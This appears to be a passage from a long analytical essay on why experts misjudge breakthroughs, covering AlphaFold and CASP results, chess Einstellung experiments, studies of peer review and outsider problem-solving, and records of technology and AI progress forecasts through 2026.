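AlQuraishi called the 2018 result an indictment of academic science. Dozens of groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total, had worked on the problem for decades and lost to a newcomer with a team of about ten. Besides the secrecy, he blamed the near absence of professional software engineers in university laboratories. In 2020 he put more weight on organisation. DeepMind's researchers had years of experience and worked full-time on a shared goal, while university groups depend on students who soon leave and need individual credit. The summary of AlphaFold 2 listed 18 joint first authors, and credit shared that widely would do little for most academic careers.

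He was harsher about drug companies. They had much more reason than Google to care about proteins, and some held private collections of structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families, yet they had done almost no research on prediction methods. He asked readers to imagine a drug company winning an image recognition contest while the technology companies hardly noticed. His later essay weakens this charge. He wrote there that structure prediction would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, since most of the cost comes in later stages, and that the companies should have invested mainly to attract talented researchers. A firm that chose not to invest may therefore have made a sensible commercial decision.

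A simpler explanation for DeepMind's success is computing power. The company trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on about 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, which it roughly estimated were equivalent to 100 to 200 ordinary graphics processors. Baker's and Zhang's groups said they had used about four graphics processors. The Oxford student estimated that repeating the final training on rented machines would cost between $25,000 and $200,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. Testing the designs that did not work was more expensive and probably brought the total to several million dollars.

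Computing power alone was not enough, though. Microsoft and the Chinese technology company Tencent also entered in 2020 and finished far behind, although they may have put in much less effort. AlQuraishi had attributed about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to its simple ideas and half to engineering, but the two causes are hard to separate because, as he added, a team unable to test ideas so quickly would probably not have found those ideas.

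The problem also suited a company like DeepMind unusually well. It had a clear goal, plenty of public data and a ranking every two years, and by the late 2010s most of the remaining work was machine learning. AlQuraishi thought such a team was excellent at answering questions but no better than others at asking them. Forecasters could have noticed these features of the problem in 2018 without knowing the company's plans.

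### What AlphaFold 2 solved

AlphaFold 2 could predict the stable shape of most single protein chains, given a set of related sequences. It did not show the steps by which a chain folds into that shape. AlQuraishi argued in 2020 that most of the other open problems, such as predicting how several proteins fit together, had become matters of engineering. He recognised that far fewer known structures of such complexes were available to learn from, but did not expect this to be a serious obstacle.

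He was partly right. In the 2022 contest, teams using methods based on AlphaFold made a huge improvement on complexes. Two years later, progress had largely stalled, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), an overview by the contest's organisers.

There was little left to gain for most single proteins, because the models already agreed with experiment about as well as experimental error allows. Of 54 proteins or parts of proteins, 21 had a best score below 90, and all but three of these came from proteins at least 500 amino acids long. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) agree that the problem is largely solved for the backbone of single proteins, but they list local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations as still difficult. Related sequences also remain important. Zheng (2026) tested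 general-purpose AI coding agents in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, and they predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without it.

Complexes of an antibody and its target were among the hardest to predict in 2024. The two molecules have not evolved together, so their sequences contain no record of which parts touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* rates more than 30% of all the complexes, especially those of antibodies and their targets, as highly challenging, and reports that each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of the challenging ones.

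Small molecules bound to proteins matter most for drug design. AlphaFold 3, a later version, predicted about half of these structures accurately enough to be useful to chemists. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were poor, and did not improve when the organisers supplied the experimental structures. Deep learning did no better than older methods on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and both gave poor results without a related structure to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of data, since the public archive released only 116 RNA structures in 2024. Teams also did badly on proteins that switch between several shapes.

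CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau", and its organisers chose the categories for the 2026 contest to encourage progress in areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded. The conference opened in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team ran several prediction programs side by side and selected the best of the resulting models. The report gives rankings but no scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

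## Experiments and statistics: how experts judge new methods and how outsiders fare

AlQuraishi thought his colleagues had overlooked a simpler method because they were used to a familiar one. If experts often do this, it would help to explain why new methods surprise them. Historical cases can't show how common the problem is, but psychologists can create a similar situation in experiments. Chess suits these experiments because players' ratings measure their skill.

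### Missing a better move in chess

Psychologists call the blind spot the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring out water with jugs. He gave people five puzzles that all had the same long solution, then two that had both that solution and a much shorter one. More than 80% kept using the long method. When he set a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method.

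Solving five puzzles does not make anyone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested chess players who were at least three standard deviations above the average rated player, or about one player in 740 on a bell curve. The players saw a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves with a "smothered mate", a queen sacrifice that all young players learn, or in three moves by a less familiar route. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

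Everyone found the three-move win in the second position, so they all knew enough to find it. In the first position, all of the grandmasters found it, but only half of the international masters, 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters, the lowest rank in the group, did. The masters did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who saw only the second position and who would have almost no chance against them in a normal game.

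A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. The researchers also showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked them to guess how many players of each rank would find the better one. The experts guessed too high every time, as this table shows. (The second experiment's results are for the four harder positions, and its top row includes grandmasters.)

| Rank | First experiment: guess | First experiment: result | Second experiment: guess | Second experiment: result |
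|---|---|---|---|---|
| International master | 86% | 50% | 97% | 92% |
| Master | 74% | 18% | 89% | 69% |
| Candidate master | 59% | 0% | 73% | 35% |

In the first experiment, all the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched about as long as those who succeeded, typically eight or nine seconds compared with seven to ten. Because the familiar solution worked, they had no sign that they should keep looking. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) tracked players' eye movements and found that the first idea kept drawing their attention to the parts of the board that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. The article suggests that something similar happens when scientists interpret new data to fit a theory they already hold.

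The most practised players were the least rigid in these experiments, although Kuhn's argument about commitment might suggest the opposite. In the first experiment, each drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding the shorter win by a factor of 3.67. In the second, the strongest players sometimes noticed the less familiar move before the familiar one. The researchers think stronger players have stored more patterns in finer detail, so a rare solution comes to mind more easily.

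The third experiment most closely resembles what happens in a stalled field. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw a position in which a well-known plan works, then one in which a small change ruins it, and all of them solved both. The third position kept that change, but other small changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most of those who failed had considered the plan and rejected it. Engineers who dismissed the jet engine in the 1930s because earlier turbines were inefficient may have made a similar mistake, since a sound reason for rejecting an idea can stop applying without anyone rechecking it.

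Chess is an imperfect model of research. The experiments always contained a better move, and the players in the first two already knew the idea behind it, whereas a forecaster may have to judge a method that nobody has yet made to work. A field also has many people searching for years, and only one of them has to find the answer. The grandmasters' perfect score in the first experiment may overstate their ability, because the statistical model the researchers fitted to the results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of success.

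### Experts as judges of proposals

Forecasters usually have to judge other people's ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied how scientists do this in a real competition for research ideas at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 proposals on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school as evaluators, including some who had never published on these diseases. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

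The researchers measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's own work by comparing the subject keywords that a librarian gave the proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. In the strictest analysis, the closest pairings scored 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, about a third of the standard deviation of all the scores. Because the researchers assigned proposals at random, they could conclude that closeness itself lowered the scores.

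The researchers think that specialists gave lower scores because they notice more faults. Rivalry does not fit the details. Scores fell steadily with closeness, with no sudden drop for proposals that might compete directly with the evaluator's own work, and close evaluators were no harsher than others towards novel proposals. The researchers also found signs that specialists could better distinguish the strongest proposals from one another. The specialists' lower scores were therefore not necessarily wrong, and nobody knew which proposals would have turned out well.

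Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study by Li that found almost the opposite. At the US National Institutes of Health, proposals were more likely to win funding if they cited members of the grant committees there. But those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed proposals together, so familiarity with the applicants may have mattered. The experts at the medical school did not know whether a proposal came from an outsider, so their scores cannot show whether experts discount ideas because of who offers them.

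The researchers also tested how the competition's evaluators treated new ideas. They measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Evaluators gave higher scores to more novel proposals up to a point, but they scored the most novel fifth lower. A straight line fitted to the data gives a difference of 2.67 points between the least and most novel proposals, but it fits poorly because scores rise and then fall with novelty.

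The evidence for this result is weaker than for the one on closeness, because the researchers could not assign novelty at random and had enough information on the applicants for only 689 of the scores. They tried to control for the quality of the applicants and proposals, but conceded that highly novel ideas may be worse on average. If the penalty is a bias, specialists do not seem to have more of it than other scientists, since evaluators from outside the field marked down the most novel proposals about as much.

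### Experts as judges of finished work

Journals seem to favour novel research. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, two in biology (*Cell* and *Cell Reports*) and 47 in the physical sciences. They called a manuscript novel if it cited journals that other papers rarely cited together. The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts overall, and the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.

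Most of this preference came from editors. At the journals with data on reviewers, novelty made little difference to reviewers' recommendations, and reviewers did not disagree more about novel papers than about others. Among papers that reviewers liked equally well, editors at *Cell* accepted the most novel fifth at a rate 18.1 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth.

Familiar elements helped even more. The researchers also measured how conventional the typical pair of journals in each reference list was. The most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. A paper can score high on both measures if it makes a few unusual connections and otherwise stays close to established work, and papers like this generally did best. (*Cell* was an exception, preferring less conventional papers.)

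The study's biggest weakness is that it omits most unpublished papers, because the researchers usually needed the published version of a paper to measure its novelty. They could not trace 46% of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected, and they analysed only about 15% of those submitted to the physics publisher. If the most radical papers were also the most likely to remain unpublished, the results overstate how readily journals accept novel work. The researchers doubt that the omission severely distorts the results, because novelty at submission also predicted acceptance in a smaller set of *Cell* manuscripts.

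The two studies measured novelty differently, so they may not conflict. But Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom that would explain the difference if it is real. Experts, by definition, think a surprising idea is probably wrong. Someone submitting a paper can try to change their minds with results, which a grant applicant doesn't yet have.

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator gives a surprising idea a 10% chance of being right and a conventional one 80%. If grants go to the ideas most likely to work, the conventional one wins. Now suppose both teams do the research and get results that would be fifty times as likely if their idea were right as if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the surprising idea's chance of being right rises from 10% to 85%, and the conventional one's from 80% to 99.5%. An editor who wants papers that change what readers believe should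 prefer the surprising one. An unbiased evaluator can therefore rank the surprising idea lower as a grant proposal and higher as a finished paper.

This pattern fits the historical cases well. Physicists accepted fission, and biologists accepted AlphaFold 2, almost as soon as they saw the evidence. An expert asked for a forecast, like the grant evaluator, has no results yet to consider. People who doubted the Wrights in 1905 were in between, because they had heard of a result but could not inspect it.

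Stories of rejected breakthroughs can make experts look worse than this. *Nature*, for example, turned down Enrico Fermi's important paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality". Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect a selection effect, since case studies of peer review tend to cover its failures.

### Problems that had defeated the insiders

InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, provided unusually good data on how often outsiders succeed. Firms used its website to post research problems they had been unable to solve and offer prizes for solutions. Anyone could enter, and the firms did not know who had submitted each solution.

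Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, from 26 firms in ten countries. Up to 80,000 people had registered with the site, but only 993 submitted anything. They solved 49 of the problems, about 30%, and 59 people shared the prizes. Most of the firms had already tried to solve their problems themselves, in some cases for years.

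The researchers asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem lay from their own field, on a scale of 1 to 7. They got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Solvers who said the problem was further from their field were more likely to have won, by 3.3% for each step on the scale, or roughly 20% from one end to the other. The advantage is modest, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. When the researchers left out people who had worked in teams, the effect shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant.

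Women were also more likely to win, and the researchers linked this to women's exclusion from the inner circles of science. They estimated the advantage at 23.4%, but only seven of the winners who answered the survey were women. Women who read a problem were also less likely than men to submit a solution. Perhaps they entered only when they had a strong answer, which would raise their success rate even if being outside the inner circle gave them no special insight.

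About two-thirds of the people in the survey had doctorates, so being an outsider did not mean being an amateur. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solution, against 33 for the others. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their answer at least partly on an existing solution, either their own or someone else's. This suggests that the outsider and new-method explanations are linked, because an outsider may bring a method that is routine in one field to another where it is new. In a case the researchers cite, a physicist used principles of electromagnetism to solve a problem that a firm had treated as chemical engineering.

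The firms had already failed to solve these problems, which limits how far the results apply to research in general. When a firm's own chemists solved a problem, the firm had no reason to post it, so the data leave out most of the insiders' successes. Another chemist who tried a posted problem might also have repeated an approach that had already failed. Outsiders may therefore have an advantage mainly where insiders are stuck. That is still useful to forecasters, because a field that has stalled for years resembles InnoCentive's problems more than a steadily advancing field does.

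The solved problems received an average of 16.8 submissions and the unsolved ones 7.0. Easier problems may have attracted more entries, but we would also expect this difference if each attempt had only a small chance of success. Jeppesen and Lakhani give the historical example of the British prize of 1714 for finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could provide a solution, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. The prize also attracted a great many other proposals, which accounts of it rarely mention.

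### Outsiders in the scientific literature

InnoCentive's winners solved problems that firms had already defined. To study discoveries more generally, researchers need a way to identify important ones, and they usually count citations. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, used tens of millions of papers and patents to build a model that predicts which topics and which cited journals will appear together. Work with the most improbable combinations, according to the model, was more likely to be among the 10% most cited. The paper links these surprising advances to outsiders from distant disciplines.

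Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that other fields cited novel papers significantly more, but the papers' own field did not. Recognition came late, and the papers appeared in less influential journals than expected. Unlike the results from the 49 journals, this suggests that specialists are slow to use new ideas even after publication. Novel research was also riskier, because its outcomes varied more.

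Citations are only a rough guide to importance. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026) notes that they vary between fields, depend on social influences and miss some kinds of scientific value. A paper in the top tenth can also fall far short of a breakthrough. Results can change with the method of counting. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes a study of Dutch physics in which programmes that reached into other fields had less impact than those at the core of physics, but the gap was smaller on measures of relative impact.

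In their 2019 paper *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied whether established scientists keep outsiders away. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's view that a new truth prevails only because "its opponents eventually die". They compared areas of the life sciences in which a leading researcher had died while still active with similar areas whose leaders had survived. After a death, the leader's former collaborators published less in the area and other scientists published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

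Outsiders in that study are people who had not collaborated with the leader, and many were established scientists in neighbouring areas. The comparison is good evidence that a leader's presence discourages outsiders from entering, but not that the leader would have misjudged their work. They may have stayed away because they expected a hostile reception, or because competing with such a productive scientist looked like a poor use of their time.

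### The pivot penalty

The largest study to find that outsiders do worse is *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), in which Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' previous work. The further researchers moved from their own area, the less impact their new work had. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, with or without collaborators and funding, and it has grown over recent decades.

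Hill and colleagues tested whether moving to a new area carries a penalty only because weaker researchers, having had little success in their own area, move more often. They looked at outside events that pushed or pulled people into new areas, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and again found a penalty. Experience in an area therefore seems to make research more successful.

A referee's report on the study, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but says that the study explores the possible benefits of pivoting too little. The referee also suggests that the penalty might partly reflect the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Timing could matter if newcomers' work, like the novel papers that Wang and colleagues studied, takes longer to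 win recognition.

### How outsiders can do worse and still win

A lower average does not rule out a large share of the rare successes. A large group can produce many of them even if each member has a poor chance, as the calculation with a hundred outside teams showed. A group's results may also vary more widely. Suppose the quality of work by people close to their previous research follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People far from theirs average −1, but with a standard deviation of 1.5. With these made-up numbers, the chance that a piece of work reaches each level is as follows:

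| Standard reached | Close to previous work | Far from previous work |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of work by the first group | 10% | 6.4% |
| Top 5% | 5% | 3.9% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.32% |

The newcomers do worse on average and are less likely to reach the top 10% or 5%, but they are about three times as likely to produce something in the top 0.1%. Any study that stops at the top 5% would miss this advantage. The advantage depends on the newcomers' wider spread, because they would do worse at every level if both groups had a standard deviation of 1.

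The studies of judgement measure averages. Boudreau and colleagues compared average scores, and Teplitskiy and colleagues acceptance rates. Jeppesen and Lakhani measured success more directly, but about one in eight of their survey respondents had won, too many for winning to count as an extreme outcome. Shi and Evans looked at the top 10% of papers, and the study of scientists' deaths also considered highly cited work. Hill and colleagues mainly counted highly cited papers, so the pivot penalty is not just a difference in averages. None of these studies covers outcomes extreme enough to show who produces breakthroughs on the scale of powered flight. The wider spread that Wang and colleagues found gives some support to the numbers in the table, but they measured the novelty of papers, not how far their authors had moved.

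That difference may also explain why Shi and Evans seem to contradict Hill and colleagues. A physicist who applies a familiar technique to a biological problem can surprise biologists while still relying on much of the same knowledge. Someone who abandons physics to learn biology moves much further from their earlier work, but may produce nothing that surprises biologists. The most successful outsiders may be those who keep their method and change the problem they work on.

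Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, reached a similar view after comparing three papers that measured distance in different ways. In all three, people usually gained the most from knowledge that was close to their own but distinct from it. John Jumper, a protein specialist at an artificial intelligence company, fits that pattern better than he fits the popular picture of an outsider.

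## Forecast records: how often experts are too slow or too fast

Books of failed predictions cannot show how often experts err, even if every quotation is accurate, because they leave out forecasts that were right, such as a physicist's statement in 1960 that fusion power was decades away. Compilers also prefer eminent speakers, blunt wording and forecasts that were soon proved wrong.

A complete history of breakthroughs would have the same problem. Suppose a field's experts dismissed 1,000 claims, ten of which were true. A historian who looked only at the ten breakthroughs would find that the experts missed every one, even though 99% of their dismissals were correct. A list of breakthroughs therefore can't test Clarke's law, which is about all the things scientists call impossible.

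Researchers can reduce the problem by taking every forecast from a given source, however it turned out. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes the largest collection of this kind, about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, so events given a 30% probability occurred about 30% of the time, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Studies of long-range technology forecasts are much smaller, and their results vary more.

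### Technology forecasts that have come due

In the 1990s several writers described how armies would fight in 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about technology from five such sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists how far each had come true. A system counted as available if anyone in the world had fully demonstrated it, offered it for sale or put it into use. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired directly at a visible target, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 0.50.

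Kott and Perconti compare this with earlier studies. In 2002 Albright checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, and found a similar gap between computing and everything else. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 scenarios for mental health care, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked these forecasts in 2011 and found that 13 were right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty. Fye and colleagues (2013) reported far lower success rates.

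| Study | Years ahead | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | About 80% for computers and communications, under about 50% in other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 29 | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | 14% |

Much of the difference may come from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, the event had to come between about 2013 and 2027. If the predicted machine had reached the market in 2005, the forecast would have failed by their standard but passed by that of Kott and Perconti, who checked only whether the machine existed by 2020.

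Kott and Perconti's rule also makes excess optimism easier to detect than excess pessimism. Most of the 81 statements said that something would exist by 2020, so a miss usually means that the forecaster was too optimistic. A forecaster who predicted that something would arrive in 2020 when it arrived in 2005 was too pessimistic, but still gets full marks. The high scores for sensors and computing may therefore partly reflect faster progress than expected. The researchers also didn't look for technologies that arrived without a forecast, which they call a profound limitation. Their study is good evidence that long-range forecasts can be right, but it can't show how often experts miss a breakthrough.

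Cost forecasts avoid this difficulty because they can be too high or too low. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from simple models that extend past data. One such model is Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every case.

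The experts in that study would have made better forecasts if they had extrapolated more. So would the computer scientists who predicted in 2012 that computers would need at least ten more years to beat the best human Go players. Extending a trend leads to large errors when a new method arrives, but an expert who ignores the trend may do worse even without a new method.

### When AI researchers were too fast

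In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both took about forty years. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and a computer beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon also forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.

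Simon was as close to the research as anyone could be. He had helped write one of the first programs that proved theorems, and he overestimated how far its methods would carry. In the terms of the S-curve, he saw the steep part of one method and assumed that it would last. (Simon's forecast is famous because it failed, so it says no more about the typical AI researcher of 1965 than Newcomb's does about the typical scientist of 1903.)

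### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected a much better sample in 2016, when she asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander scored the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

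Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people. This time, by 2023, nine milestones had come sooner than the median forecast and none later, but no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic because the earliest median date was 2024. The researchers surveyed had also named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of each milestone. If those estimates were sound, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived before that year, but eight already had. The eight errors were not independent, since ChatGPT alone met five of the milestones three months after the survey.

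Some forecasts gave future dates for milestones that had already been met. A program beat champion poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected this to happen in 2027. Secrecy can't explain that mistake, because the result had been in the news. Some respondents may have assumed that nothing on the list had happened yet. But respondents as a group did no better on the five milestones that ChatGPT was about to meet, which they predicted were four to ten years away.

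Alexander suspects that many researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the median forecast moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if researchers had always given the same number of years. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. In 2016 the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2138, although Grace meant the two questions to be equivalent. When AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the dates were earlier, 2047 and 2116, but still about seventy years apart.

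The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included both domain experts and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events but need not know the subject. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, scored 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, which summarises the results from 169 participants, reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, so neither consistently underestimated technological progress.

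On AI, experts were less wrong than superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models beat expectations on three standard tests. Experts had given about a 21% chance to the result that models achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, while superforecasters had given it about 9%. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 25% and 7%. Superforecasters usually do well by relying on how often things have changed in the past, but this may have worked against them because AI was changing unusually fast.

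### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made since early 2025, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less so, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

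In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

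Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, but he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread low test scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

Not every group was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than Todd's, even though Todd's was for a year later. The respondents were also nearly right about a test of AI research skills, but their forecast for a computer security test was 20 percentage points too low. They may have been following AI more closely than most, or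 given more weight to an OpenAI model that had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

Todd's scoring also covers a single period of fast progress. Scores on mathematics and programming tests and the revenue of the companies that sell the models tend to rise together, so a dozen forecasts that were too slow are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in employment and economic output.

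### Whether company leaders had better information

AI companies finish models months before they release them. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff could have answered Grace's 2022 survey with knowledge that no university researcher had. Companies also hold back results. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts how OpenAI published 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026, most of which outsiders could only guess at until then.

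A lead of several months would help with forecasts for the next six months, the range in which Todd thinks leaders did well, but much less with forecasts several years ahead. Around September 2024, Vlad Tenev, who runs the mathematical AI company Harmonic, suggested that people working with AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2029, according to the notes page *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. His forecast was about three years too slow. Researchers asked that December about comparable problems were too slow by decades. Tenev can't have been hiding a proof, so he must have had a different view of how fast AI would improve.

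People outside the companies also made good forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described unusually fast progress, and Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace it described. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, so he may have had some inside knowledge, though not of models developed after he left. He had also written a detailed forecast of 2026 in August 2021, which he graded himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Todd improved his own forecasts with public data.

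Leaders have another advantage, because they decide how much their companies spend and on what, so a forecast that a model will write most of a company's software is partly a statement of the company's plans. They also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and optimists look well informed when progress beats expectations. Simon was also an optimist with inside knowledge, and his 1965 forecast was badly wrong.

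Scoring by exact deadlines makes the leaders look much worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had scored five prominent forecasts and marked four as missed. Three of these had 2025 deadlines. Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce during the year. The fourth was by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning but an outsider to radiology, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years.

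The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so it has a selection effect of its own. Its verdicts are also compatible with Todd's. If a leader says something will take one year, an academic says ten, and it takes two, the leader has missed the deadline but is much closer than the academic.

The boldest forecasts cannot be judged yet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, far sooner than most members of an expert panel did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also notes this gap. Researchers could test whether private information explains it by checking whether the gap closes each time the companies release what they have been working on. If leaders and academics still disagree once they have seen the same models, they disagree about the pace of progress.

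### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers, though irregular, never stray far from their expected frequency. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge released about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. By the next day several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

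The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each, so forecasters had often used the problems as a measure of AI. OpenAI solved another, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 |
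| AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 2037 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | About 2054 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
| Terence Tao, 2026 | AI helps prove the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, late 2026 | Someone solves another Millennium problem by the end of the year | 10% |

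The superforecasters did not dismiss the possibility by giving it a 10% chance. If the question left about three months, the same rate would give a 34% chance over a full year. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not rule out an early success either. The estimated chance was 38% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), which 230 people had answered by November 2025. On a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. That question required the AI to work alone and the solution to be published in a journal, so part of the delay they predicted was time for publication.

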